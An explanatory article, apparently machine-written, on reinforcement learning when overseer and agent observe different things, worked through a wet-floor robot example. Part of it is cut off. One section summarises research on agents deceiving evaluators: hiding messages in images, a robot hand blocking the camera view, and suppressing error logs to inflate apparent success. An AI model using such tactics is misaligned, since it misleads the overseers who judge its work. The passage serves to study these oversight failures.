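# What feedback can fix when overseer and agent observe different things

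## The setting: an overseer who sees more than the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, improves through trial and a signal of how well it did. For many tasks nobody can write that signal down in advance, so an overseer supplies it. The overseer is a person or system that trains or guides the agent by rating its behaviour, comparing its attempts, demonstrating the task or correcting mistakes. The overseer and the agent may observe different things. For example, a supervisor beside a warehouse robot may notice a film of water that the robot's camera does not pick up. The supervisor's feedback on the robot's driving will then depend on something the robot could not take into account.

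### States, observations and the wet floor

Suppose the robot has to cross a floor that is dry with probability 0.8 and wet with probability 0.2. It can go fast or slowly.

| | Dry floor (0.8) | Wet floor (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A state describes the situation completely, in the sense that once we know the present state and action, knowing earlier events doesn't help us predict what comes next. A trajectory is a sequence of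 states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the agent aims for a policy with the highest expected return. The robot's task has two states, two actions and a single step, so its return is just its reward.

If the robot knew the state, it would go fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones, and average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. But it only has an observation, here a camera image of grey floor that looks the same wet or dry. Perceptual aliasing is when several situations produce the same observation for the agent.

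A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this limitation by adding to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state after each action. The agent's choice can depend only on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The idea came from operations research, and *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) set it out for artificial intelligence.

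An agent can infer much more from its history than from its latest observation alone. In an example from the same paper, an agent moves left or right along four cells numbered 0 to 3. The goal is cell 2, and the agent can observe only whether it is there. It starts in cell 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability. If it moves right and does not see the goal, it cannot have started in cell 1, so it either moved from 0 to 1 or started in 3 and bumped into the wall. If it moves right again and still does not see the goal, it can infer that it is in cell 3, even though all its non-goal observations were identical.

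Cassandra and colleagues call the accumulated result of such inferences a belief state. It assigns a probability to each possible state, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. If the agent has a correct model of the environment, the belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing an action, a result they credit to Åström (1965). The worth of an action under a belief is its average reward over the states, weighted by their probabilities.

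If the robot assigns probability p to a wet floor, going fast is worth 10 − 40p on average and going slowly is worth 6, so going fast is better only when p is below 0.1. Nothing in the robot's history changes p from 0.2, so its best policy is to go slowly every time, for an average of 6.

### Adding the overseer

The overseer observes the same state as the agent but has its own observation function. In the example, it stands in the corridor and can see whether the floor is wet. Wetness is then a hidden feature, meaning that the overseer sees it but the agent's observations do not contain it. The overseer can convey what it sees to the agent only through feedback, which comes in several forms.

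*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single way to interpret these forms of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice the human made from an often unstated set of options, and assumes the human is exponentially more likely to choose options with higher reward. To learn from the choice, the agent has to work out what the options were and which robot behaviour each stands for.

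With a numerical reward, the overseer attaches a number to what the agent did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as an equation that sets the trajectory's reward equal to that number. A robot that receives −30 after a fast crossing learns exactly what that crossing was worth, but nothing directly about what a slow one would have earned. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also points out that people struggle to give numerical rewards consistently and often enough.

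In a comparison, the overseer chooses between two trajectories, and the agent learns that the chosen one is worth at least as much as the other. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring a trajectory is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its return minus the other's. If the overseer compares a fast and a slow crossing of the same dry floor, the fast one's return is 4 higher, so it is preferred about 98 percent of the time. On a wet floor, the slow one's return is 36 higher, so it is almost always preferred. The frequencies over many comparisons therefore give information about the size of the difference as well as its sign. A single comparison gives very little information, and the *Survey* cites work showing that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to treating noise as reward.

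In a demonstration, the overseer does the task itself, for example by steering the robot with a joystick. Jeon and colleagues interpret this as an implicit choice among all possible trajectories, so one demonstration implies many inequalities, each stating that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as one alternative. The demonstrator relies on its own observations, so it will drive fast or slowly depending on differences in a floor that looks uniformly grey to the robot.

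Corrections and interventions both improve on something the agent did or was doing, and the *Survey* separates them by timing. A correction comes after the act, when the overseer supplies a better version that the agent can compare with the original. An intervention comes during the act, when the overseer takes the controls or hits the stop button, so one can only estimate what the agent would otherwise have done. Jeon and colleagues show that a stop is still informative by treating it as a preference for the robot's path so far, followed by standing still, over the path the robot was about to take.

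The timing of feedback matters more when the overseer has a better view than the robot. A score of −30 arrives after the crossing is over. It can change the robot's policy for later crossings, when the floor may be dry, but it cannot help with the crossing it describes. If the overseer brakes the robot halfway across, the braking becomes part of the robot's history for that crossing and is good evidence that the floor under its wheels is wet.

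### Who sees what

One party sees more than the other if its observation always determines the other's, but not vice versa. This gives four possible cases. The overseer and agent may see the same things. The overseer may see more, as in the wet floor example. The agent may see more, as it would if the robot had a moisture sensor and the overseer had only a blurry ceiling camera. Or each may see something the other doesn't, as when the overseer sees the water and only the robot can feel how heavy its load is.

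Theory began with the case where overseer and agent both see everything. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the human sees the whole state, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. When alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, dropped this assumption, they mostly studied agents that see more than their overseers. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, motivates its model of shutdown by the private information an AI may have in the settings where shutdown matters most. This focus is fairly easy to explain, since capable agents work through logs, web pages and code that nobody has time to read, and an agent that can exploit its overseer's ignorance is more alarming than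 one that is too cautious.

Paul Christiano posed an early version of this as the problem of informed oversight. jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an overseer that wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in the pixels. The overseer cannot detect such messages, so it has to give every cat picture the same score, with or without a message. Superior intelligence doesn't help, because the overseer lacks information the agent came across while producing the output. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add that a human with full access may still lack the competence to judge, as with a long attempted proof. Their examples include a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators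 watching the video approved.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed the theory for an agent that sees the full state and a human who sees only observations. The human forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever trajectory looks better under that belief. Training on these preferences as if the human saw everything produces a policy that maximises how good things look to the human. Cassandra and colleagues remark that an agent in a POMDP cannot profit by deluding itself, because its belief follows from a correct model. The overseer's belief need not follow from a correct model, so the agent may profit by deluding the overseer.

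Two failures follow. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the human overestimate its results by more than the truly best policy would, and so looks better. One of the paper's toy agents has to install software and can suppress the error messages. If the evaluator trusts a clean log too much, suppressing errors earns the best feedback. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value to reduce the human's underestimation of it, for instance by printing long logs nobody wants so that a sceptical evaluator can see the installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation for the human, a policy that is best by the feedback but not truly best must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that the feedback ranks lower. In their small simulations, modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly recovered the best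 policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had missed it, though they attribute one of the three to luck.

The example most similar to the wet floor is in their appendix. An agent can choose a, b or c. Each choice leads to an end state of the same name, except that c occasionally leads to a instead. Choosing c is truly best, but the human cannot tell state b from state c, so the two states get the same score whatever preferences the human expresses. If that score is higher than a's, the agent picks b, because b carries no risk of ending in a. If it is lower, the agent picks a. No feedback from this human could make the agent prefer c, because the human cannot reward state c more than state b.

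In this setting, the overseer sees more than the agent. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to behave the same way in both, however finely the overseer grades the results. The obstacle is now in the policy, whereas before it was in the score. Lang and colleagues' agent could act on the difference between b and c but has no incentive to, while the robot has a 36-point incentive to slow down on water but cannot tell when the water is there.

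### Three reasons for not using a feature

An overseer who sees the robot speed across a wet floor cannot tell from the behaviour alone why it did so. The robot's sensors may not have registered that the floor was wet. If wet and dry floors produce the same camera image, no processing of that image can distinguish them. Spaan (2012) describes such sensing limits as routine in robotics, where on-board sensors often cover only the robot's immediate surroundings and may leave it unsure even of its own position.

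The robot may also lack information it observed earlier. Suppose a warning sign stands at the door, and the robot has passed it by the time it chooses its speed. The sign is in the robot's observation history, but a policy that reads only the current image cannot use it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual remedies, which are to give the agent its last several observations together or to use a recurrent network that carries a running summary from step to step.

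The third possibility is that the learned representation ignores the feature. The camera may record a faint sheen that reveals the water, but the network that compresses the image into a few hundred numbers produces the same numbers with or without the sheen. The robot's choices then can't depend on it. Further training can sometimes change this, because the evidence is in the input, provided the network is able to represent the difference.

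Only the sensor failure makes wetness a hidden feature in the strict sense. With the sign or the sheen, the robot's history already contains the information it needs, and a better memory or a better network could in principle use it. The basic example has neither. Measuring that robot against a controller that sees the floor would be unfair, because part of the gap between them is what *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) calls an information penalty, which the learner cannot remove. But the overseer in the corridor does see the floor, and counts both a fast crossing on water and a slow crossing on dry ground as mistakes. Which of these mistakes could any amount of feedback remove?

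## Perceptual aliasing: when different situations look the same to the agent

Confusing two situations doesn't always make an agent perform worse. A robot that cannot tell a wet floor from a dry one earns 6 on average, while a better-informed robot would earn 9.2. But if the robot cannot tell blue walls from green ones, it drives just as well. Before asking which mistakes feedback could remove, it helps to know when aliasing does harm, and whether it makes the agent's estimates worse or limits the choices open to it.

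### A corridor with two states that look alike

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, defined perceptual aliasing for robots that attend to only a few objects at a time. What such a robot registers depends on where it is looking, so one state of the world can produce several internal states, and one internal state can stand for several states of the world. Their term covers both cases, but only the second matters for the wet floor. Treating several situations as the same can be useful when they call for the same action, since the agent has much less to learn, but it causes problems when they call for different actions.

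Their example is a corridor of eight states, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, with the goal as the eighth. The agent can step left or right. Entering the goal earns a reward of 5000, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.8. The best policy is always to step right, which makes a state d steps from the goal worth 5000 × 0.8^(d−1). State 2 is five steps away and worth 2048, while state 5 is two steps away and worth 4000. Now suppose the agent can't tell states 2 and 5 apart but can recognise all the others.

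The agent learns by one-step Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a at observation x and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ max_b Q(x′, b)

where r is the reward it just received, x′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The agent doesn't wait for the full return. It uses its estimate at the next observation as a stand-in for everything that will follow. When each observation identifies the state, this works: Watkins showed in 1989 that the method then finds the best policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action and shrinks its learning steps appropriately.

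Suppose the agent starts with the right policy and so visits states 2 and 5 equally often. The table compares each state's true value with the value that one-step learning would converge to and the average return the agent collects from each observation onward.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1311 | 1638 | 2048 | 2560 | 3200 | 4000 | 5000 |
| One-step learning | 1720 | 2151 | 2688 | 1720 | 2151 | 2688 | 5000 |
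| Average of full returns | 1311 | 1638 | 3024 | 2560 | 3200 | 3024 | 5000 |

One-step learning gives the merged state a value of 2688, which is too high for state 2 and too low for state 5. The error then spreads to neighbouring states. At state 3, stepping right to state 4 has an estimated value of 0.8 × 2151 = 1720, while stepping left to the merged state has an estimated value of 0.8 × 2688 = 2151. So the agent steps left, away from the goal. It can't tell that this step always leads to state 2 and never to state 5, which is two steps from the goal.

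This false peak, which Whitehead and Ballard call an aberrational maximum, is unstable. While the agent shuttles between states 2 and 3, it rarely reaches state 5, so the value of the merged state falls until stepping right looks better again. The agent then resumes its visits to state 5, the peak returns, and the agent turns around again. Whitehead and Ballard conclude that the agent never settles on a policy, even if it starts with the best one.

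Yet the best action in both merged states is to step right, so an agent that always does so collects the full return without knowing which of the two it is in. The agent fails because its learning rule assumes that what follows an observation depends only on that observation. An agent that compared full returns would not make this mistake, because stepping left once from state 3 and then going right earns 1638, while going right immediately earns 2560.

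Whitehead and Ballard introduce consistency to describe which merged states are safe. An internal decision, meaning an internal state paired with an action, is consistent if every real decision it represents has the same optimal value. An internal state is consistent if it has a consistent decision whose action is best in every world state the internal state represents. The merged state in the corridor is inconsistent because its optimal values, 2048 and 4000, differ. Consistency is therefore a stricter condition than an agent needs to act well, since it rules out some merged states in which a single action is always right.

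Their remedy lets the agent shift its attention before acting, and resets a view's value to zero if that value overestimated what followed. It relies on a deterministic world and on every world state having at least one consistent view. The robot doesn't meet the second condition, because its camera has no consistent view of the wet floor.

### Two states that need opposite actions

In the corridor, the agent could do as well as if it saw everything. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example where it can't. The example has two states, which look the same to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of R and moves the world to the other state, while B earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. In the other state, A and B swap roles.

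With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that always chooses A earns 1 at most once. After that, the world stays in the state where A is wrong, so the return is at best 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8. Always choosing B is no better. An agent that flips a coin at each step has an average return of 0.

Randomising helps here because the agent's own behaviour determines which state it faces. If it chooses A with probability p at every step, it does well only when its choice differs from the previous one, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Its average reward after the first step is therefore 4p(1 − p) − 1, which is −1 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0 when p is one half. Randomising doesn't help on the wet floor, because the robot's speed has no effect on whether the floor is wet. If the robot goes fast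 with probability q, it averages 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q, so any randomising lowers its average below the 6 it would get by always going slow.

An agent that alternates between A and B does much better than the coin flipper. At worst, its first action is wrong and every later one is right, for a return of −1 + 9 = 8. Alternating works because the agent's last action determines the state. After A, the world is always in the state where B is right, either because A moved it there or because it was there already. If the two starting states are equally likely, alternating has an average return of 9. No agent that starts without seeing the state can beat that, since its first action is a guess.

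Singh and colleagues use the example to establish four numbered facts about policies that respond only to the current observation, and add a fifth with another example:

1. Merging just two states can cost an arbitrarily large amount of return. Here the best fixed action falls short of the full-state optimum by 18.
2. The best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. The coin flip gains 8.
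3. The best random policy can still be arbitrarily worse than the full-state optimum. The coin flip falls short by 10.
4. The best policy may be non-stationary, which means that it changes with time, as the alternating policy does.
5. There may be no stationary policy that maximises the value of every observation at once.

The gap can be arbitrarily large largely because R is a free choice, and multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten. But the failure is serious at any scale, because the best fixed action is wrong at every step except possibly the first, even though the agent confuses only two states. Singh and colleagues conclude that an ordinary learning method cannot be expected to degrade gracefully as hidden state is added to a task.

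The fifth fact shows that it can be unclear what "best" means. In the example from Singh and colleagues, the agent has a real choice at only one observation, and making one of the actions there more likely raises the value of one observation but lowers the value of another. This can happen because changing the policy changes both the value of each state and how often each state lies behind a given observation. With full observation, one policy is best from every state, so this conflict doesn't arise. Singh and colleagues suggest judging policies by their average reward per step instead. The robot can ignore this complication because it faces one observation and takes one step.

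### What one-step and whole-return learning converge to

The corridor showed one-step learning going wrong in a particular case. Singh and colleagues proved what it does in general, for an agent that treats its observations as if they were states. When the agent evaluates a fixed policy, its one-step estimates converge to the solution of

V(x) = Σ_s P(s | x) [R(s) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | s) V(x′)]

Here P(s | x) is the long-run share of visits to observation x in which the true state is s, R(s) is the average reward in that state, and P(x′ | s) is the probability that x′ is the next observation. Whole-return learning, or Monte Carlo learning, waits for the episode to end and averages the returns that actually followed. In tasks that end, it converges to

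V(x) = Σ_s P(s | x) V(s)

where V(s) is the true value of the hidden state. Both methods average over the states behind the present observation. But one-step learning also uses an average at the next observation, and at the one after that, even when the state the agent came from would settle which state it is in now.

They illustrate the difference with an example from Richard Sutton, who developed the one-step method. Two observations, C and D, both lead to observation E with no immediate reward. An agent that came through C always receives a reward of 2 at the next step, and one that came through D always receives nothing. If both routes are equally common, E is worth 1 on average. Ignoring discounting, one-step learning therefore values C and D at 1 each, while whole-return learning correctly values them at 2 and 0.

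Aliasing can also make Q-learning's estimates depend on how the agent explores, because exploration affects how often each state lies behind an observation. Two agents that explore differently can therefore end up with different estimates for the same task. In an ordinary MDP, exploration doesn't affect what the agent eventually learns, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough. Singh and colleagues' convergence proof for the aliased case requires the exploration policy to stay fixed.

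Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, use the disagreement between the two methods to test for hidden state. They describe one-step learning as solving an "effective MDP", a fictitious task whose states are the agent's observations and whose probabilities are averages over everything hidden. In their example, a T-shaped maze, the colour of the first square, blue or red, indicates whether the agent should go up or down at the junction, but the agent can no longer see the colour there. Going up reaches the goal half the time in the effective MDP, whereas in the real maze it always does so after blue and never after red.

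A parameter λ sets how far a learner relies on its own next estimate, from one-step learning at 0 to whole-return learning at 1. Allen and colleagues prove that the estimates for two different values of λ always agree in an MDP and almost always differ in a broad class of partially observable tasks, so a difference can be a sign of hidden information. The estimates would differ in the corridor, where one method gives 2688 for the merged state and the other gives 3024. They would agree on the wet floor, because the task ends after one step and both methods average the reward, giving 2 for going fast and 6 for going slowly. These averages are correct for a robot that can't see the water, so agreement between the methods does not prove that nothing is hidden.

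### Three grades of aliasing

The corridor and the two-state task suggest a way of grading aliasing by what it harms.

| What aliasing harms | Best action in the merged states | Value of the best action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same | Blue and green walls |
| Value estimates only | Same | Different | The corridor |
| The choice of action | Different | Same or different | The two-state task, the wet floor |

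When aliasing distorts only the agent's value estimates, a better learning rule can lead the agent to the policy it would have chosen if it could observe the full state. But no learning rule can do this for an agent that relies on its current observation if situations that look the same require different actions.

Research on state abstraction approaches the same distinctions from the designer's side, by asking which states one may merge on purpose to make a task smaller. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman compared five rules for doing so, and Walsh, Li and Littman (2006), in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate their results. From strictest to loosest, the rules allow a designer to merge states when they share:

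- the same one-step model of rewards and transitions;
- the same value for each action under every policy;
- the same value for each action under the best policy;
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action, whatever its value.

Under all but the loosest rule, planning in the smaller task produces a policy that is also optimal in the original. Q-learning also finds an optimal policy under these rules. When the merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the agent explores in a fixed way, but the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. The loosest rule loses these guarantees. Q-learning can then converge to estimates that rank the wrong actions highest, though Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work. Jong and Stone proposed this rule in 2005 as a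 way to decide when an agent may ignore a feature, and called it "policy irrelevance".

Harmless aliasing satisfies the rule that merged states must have the same best action and value, which is very close to Whitehead and Ballard's consistency. The corridor satisfies only the loosest rule. In the wet floor example, the robot's camera merges wet and dry. This satisfies none of the rules, so a designer who knew the payoffs would never have done it.

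An agent can also apply such a rule itself as it learns. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, described an agent that splits an internal state in two only when the distinction is "utile", meaning that it helps the agent predict how much reward will follow. Such an agent would ignore wall colour but would separate states 2 and 5, because the returns that follow them are so different, even though the best action is the same in both. Walsh and colleagues therefore group McCallum's method with the rule that preserves the best action and its value.

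These grades depend on the rewards as much as on the sensors. If the reward for going fast on a wet floor were 7 instead of −30, going fast would be best on both floors, and the robot's inability to see water would affect only its estimates. Inaccurate estimates would do no harm in a one-step task, because no neighbouring state's estimate would depend on them.

The harm also varies in size. If going fast on a wet floor had a payoff of 5.9, going slow would be only slightly better there. A robot that always went fast would average 9.18 per crossing, against 9.2 for one that could see the water. With the actual payoff of −30, the loss from not seeing the water is 3.2 per crossing. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) bounds how much an agent can lose by merging states that are nearly alike.

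### Acting without memory

A memoryless policy chooses actions from the current observation alone, either by assigning one action to each observation or by assigning probabilities to several. Such policies require little memory or computation to run, but Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best assignment of actions to observations is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to find it in polynomial time, and such a method would also make a huge class of other problems solvable in polynomial time. Even the best assignment may be useless. Kaelbling (1996) gives an example in which an agent must find its way to a printer, and every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average.

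These are worst cases, and many tasks are easier. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) tested a method called Sarsa(λ) on several standard problems. The method keeps a fading record of the observations and actions that led to the present, and uses each new reward or surprise to adjust its value estimates for all of them, the recent ones most. It did well with λ set to 0.9, which makes it close to learning from whole returns. In one maze, the agent saw only the eight squares around it, and many places looked alike. The policy it learned took 416 steps in total to reach the goal once from each of the 46 starting squares, against 404 for an agent that knew its position. An exhaustive search by Littman had already shown that no memoryless policy of this type does better than 416.

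In a simulated office with 89 states and unreliable sensors, their memoryless agent reached the goal in 77 percent of trials. The best of the earlier methods, which tracked a belief over states, reached it in 58.6 percent, though its typical successful run was faster. An agent that uses its history well can never do worse than a memoryless one, but these belief-tracking methods relied on approximations, which evidently hurt performance more than the memory helped.

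Random policies do even better in some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) describes a way to learn them. The agent uses whole sequences of rewards to estimate the average outcome of each action at each observation, then slightly raises the probability of the actions that did better than average. Each small change improves the policy, but the process may stop at a local maximum, where only a large change could improve it further.

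Williams and Singh (1998) tried a version of this on four problems in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. In the two-state task, an agent that began by choosing A a tenth of the time came close to the ideal even split. In another problem, the agent assigned incoming jobs to three servers and could see each job's type but not how busy the servers were. Sending every job to the server designed for it placed 87 percent of jobs, while the learned random policy placed 95 percent, presumably because its random choices sent some jobs to other servers when the intended server was full.

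### What memory restores

A small grid used in both sets of experiments shows how much each kind of policy can recover. The agent has to reach a goal square while avoiding a penalty square directly below the goal, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. It can sense only whether there is a wall immediately to its east or west, so three squares look the same to it, including one next to the penalty. A memoryless agent with one fixed action per observation has to go north in all three to avoid the penalty, so in the top row it keeps bumping into the wall until it happens to slip toward the goal.

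| Policy in the grid | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| One fixed action per observation | 0.024 |
| Learned probabilities for each observation | 0.047 |
| Current observation and the previous one | 0.1124 |
| Belief over all the states | 0.12 |

Randomising roughly doubled the reward, and remembering one past observation more than quadrupled it. Loch and Singh found that remembering a second past observation did not increase the reward further. They had checked all of the policies that use one past observation, about a million, and confirmed that theirs was the best.

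Often an agent needs to remember very little. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling consider a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is carrying anything. In the middle of the track, it should go one way when empty and the other way when full. They give the cart one bit of external memory that it can read and write. The cart sets the bit when it unloads and clears it when it loads, so a policy that looks only at the track and the bit can behave perfectly.

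It is hard to know in advance what the agent will need to remember. A designer can give it its last few observations, but each extra one multiplies the number of combinations it has to learn about, and a window that is one observation too short leaves the aliasing in place. *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes U-Tree, a method that lets the agent learn what to remember. It starts with a single internal state and splits it by some feature of a present or past observation whenever a statistical test shows that the resulting states lead to different future rewards. McCallum tested it on a simulated driving task with over 21,000 world states and 2,500 possible sensor readings, where the agent sometimes had to remember three steps back. A fixed window of three readings would have had 2,500³ combinations, or more than 15 billion. U-Tree used 143 internal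 states and drove better than a policy that an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

Allen and colleagues use their test for the same purpose. They train a recurrent network with an added penalty for disagreement between its one-step and whole-return estimates. The penalty pushes the network to retain information that would make its observations behave more like states. On a set of difficult partially observable tasks, the penalty often improved performance substantially and never reduced it.

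All of these methods work only if the history contains information that helps distinguish the situations. If a warning sign stood at the door exactly when the floor was wet, remembering that one observation would raise the robot's average from 6 to 9.2. Without the sign, every crossing starts with the same history, so U-Tree could not use it to separate wet floors from dry ones, however many crossings it recorded. A recurrent network would also have no useful information to carry forward.

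## Which errors training on feedback can remove

The overseer counts a mistake whenever the robot goes fast on a wet floor or slowly on a dry one. The floor is wet on one crossing in five, so a robot that always goes fast makes a mistake on one crossing in five, and a robot that always goes slowly makes one on four in five. The slow robot still averages 6 points and the fast one only 2, because a mistake on a wet floor loses 36 points and a mistake on a dry floor loses 4. No policy using the same camera can average more than 6. Feedback that turns the fast robot into the slow one has therefore achieved all it can, even though the overseer now sees four times as many mistakes.

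### Why there is a limit

Training changes the agent's policy, but not its sensors, its available actions or the task. The policy can base its choices only on the history, so feedback can at most produce the best policy that uses only the history.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines a policy in a POMDP as a mapping from histories to actions. The overseer may score a wet crossing and a dry one differently, but the scores only affect which policy the robot ends up with. Every policy available to the robot treats the two crossings alike.

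The limit applies even if the agent can see the hidden feature during training. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that train in a simulator that reveals the complete state but have only their observations outside it. The goal is therefore a good "executable" policy, one that depends only on the observable history, and the paper measures success against the best such policy.

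Training isn't guaranteed to reach the limit. Song and colleagues note that finding a near-optimal policy is computationally intractable in the worst case, even when training reveals the state. Scores that vary with something the agent can't see also slow learning.

### Dividing regret in two

Regret is how far a policy falls short of some standard, and researchers use two different standards. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compare the agent with one that sees the state. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) compares it with the best policy that depends on the history. The difference between these standards is the information gap, so regret measured against full sight has two parts:

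V_full − V(π) = (V_full − V_hist) + (V_hist − V(π))

V(π) is the value of the agent's current policy π, V_hist is the best value attainable from its history, and V_full is the best value attainable if the agent could also see the hidden feature. The information gap is V_full − V_hist, and the decision error is V_hist − V(π). Training can reduce only the decision error, because the information gap doesn't depend on the current policy.

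| Policy | Average reward | Total regret | Information gap | Decision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Fast half the time | 4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Always slow | 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

Feedback can remove 4 of the fast robot's 7.2 points of regret by teaching it to go slowly. The other 3.2 points remain because the robot can't see the water.

This division assumes that the agent can use its whole history. Most can't, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, describe the usual alternative, an "agent state" that summarises the history, for example by keeping only the last few observations. If V_mem is the best value attainable from this summary, the decision error also has two parts:

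V_hist − V(π) = (V_hist − V_mem) + (V_mem − V(π))

The first part is a memory term. Training can't remove it unless someone also gives the agent a better memory.

If there is a warning sign at the door, a robot that reads only the current image still does best by going slowly, and its regret is still 3.2. All of that regret is now a memory term, because remembering the sign would eliminate it. The memory term can be much larger than the information gap. In the two-state task with opposite best actions, an agent that always chooses A scores on average 19 points less than an agent with full sight. Of those 19 points, 1 is the information gap, 9 are the memory term, and 9 are error that training could remove without adding memory.

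These parts can be hard to tell apart in practice. Song and colleagues tested whether agents in three simulated locomotion tasks could work out the hidden state from their observations. Prediction errors persisted, especially early in an episode. The observations may have lacked the information, or, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the network may have failed to extract it.

### What perfect information is worth

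The information gap is an old quantity in decision analysis, where it tells a buyer the most that information could be worth. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for the usual measure, the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. For a single decision, the expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = Σ_s P(s) max_a R(s, a) − max_a Σ_s P(s) R(s, a)

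where P(s) is the probability of state s and R(s, a) is the payoff of action a in that state. In the first term, the decision maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, one action has to serve for all the states. On the wet floor, the difference is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2.

Perfect information rarely exists, but its value is a useful upper bound on the value of any test. In a lecture at MIT, Richard de Neufville recommends calculating it first, since it can rule out any test that costs more. The value is never negative. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves this for any observation, since an agent could ignore what it observed and act as it would have anyway.

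The same idea extends to long sequences of decisions. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi, 2019) applies it to the maintenance of ageing structures. The paper defines the value of perfect information as the best value attainable when the true condition is visible at every step, minus the best value attainable from the default observations. In its example of a system with three deteriorating parts, perfect information would save about 25 percent of the cost of the best maintenance plan without inspections.

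The gap depends on the odds and the payoffs. When the probability p of a wet floor is below 0.1, the robot does best to go fast and loses 36 on each wet floor, so the gap is 36p. When p is above 0.1, it does best to go slowly and loses 4 on each dry floor, so the gap is 4(1 − p). The gap is largest at p = 0.1, where it is 3.6 and both speeds do equally well on average.

Song and colleagues' bound on the information gap depends mostly on the odds of misidentifying the state. Their "decodability error" is the average probability that the most likely state, given the history, is the wrong one. For the robot this is 0.2. If rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, their result implies that the gap is at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. The robot's payoffs span 40 points, so its gap can't exceed 2 × 0.2 × 40 = 16. The actual gap is much smaller because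 going slowly on a dry floor is nearly as good as going fast.

Better information can't lower the best attainable value, but it can make a particular policy worse. Andriotis and colleagues show this for the same system with a simple rule of repairing a part whenever an inspection finds it in the worst condition. The lifetime cost under this rule rose slightly, from 665.09 with inspections that were right 96 percent of the time to 665.94 with perfect inspections. Giving an agent access to a hidden feature therefore guarantees an improvement only if the agent also learns to use it well.

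### Four kinds of error

What feedback can do about an error depends on what the agent could have done instead.

| Error | Example | What feedback can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice despite sufficient observation | The robot sees a warning light and still goes fast | Remove the error |
| Failure to remember, look or ask | The robot forgets the sign it passed | Remove the error, if the agent has the memory or the action it needs |
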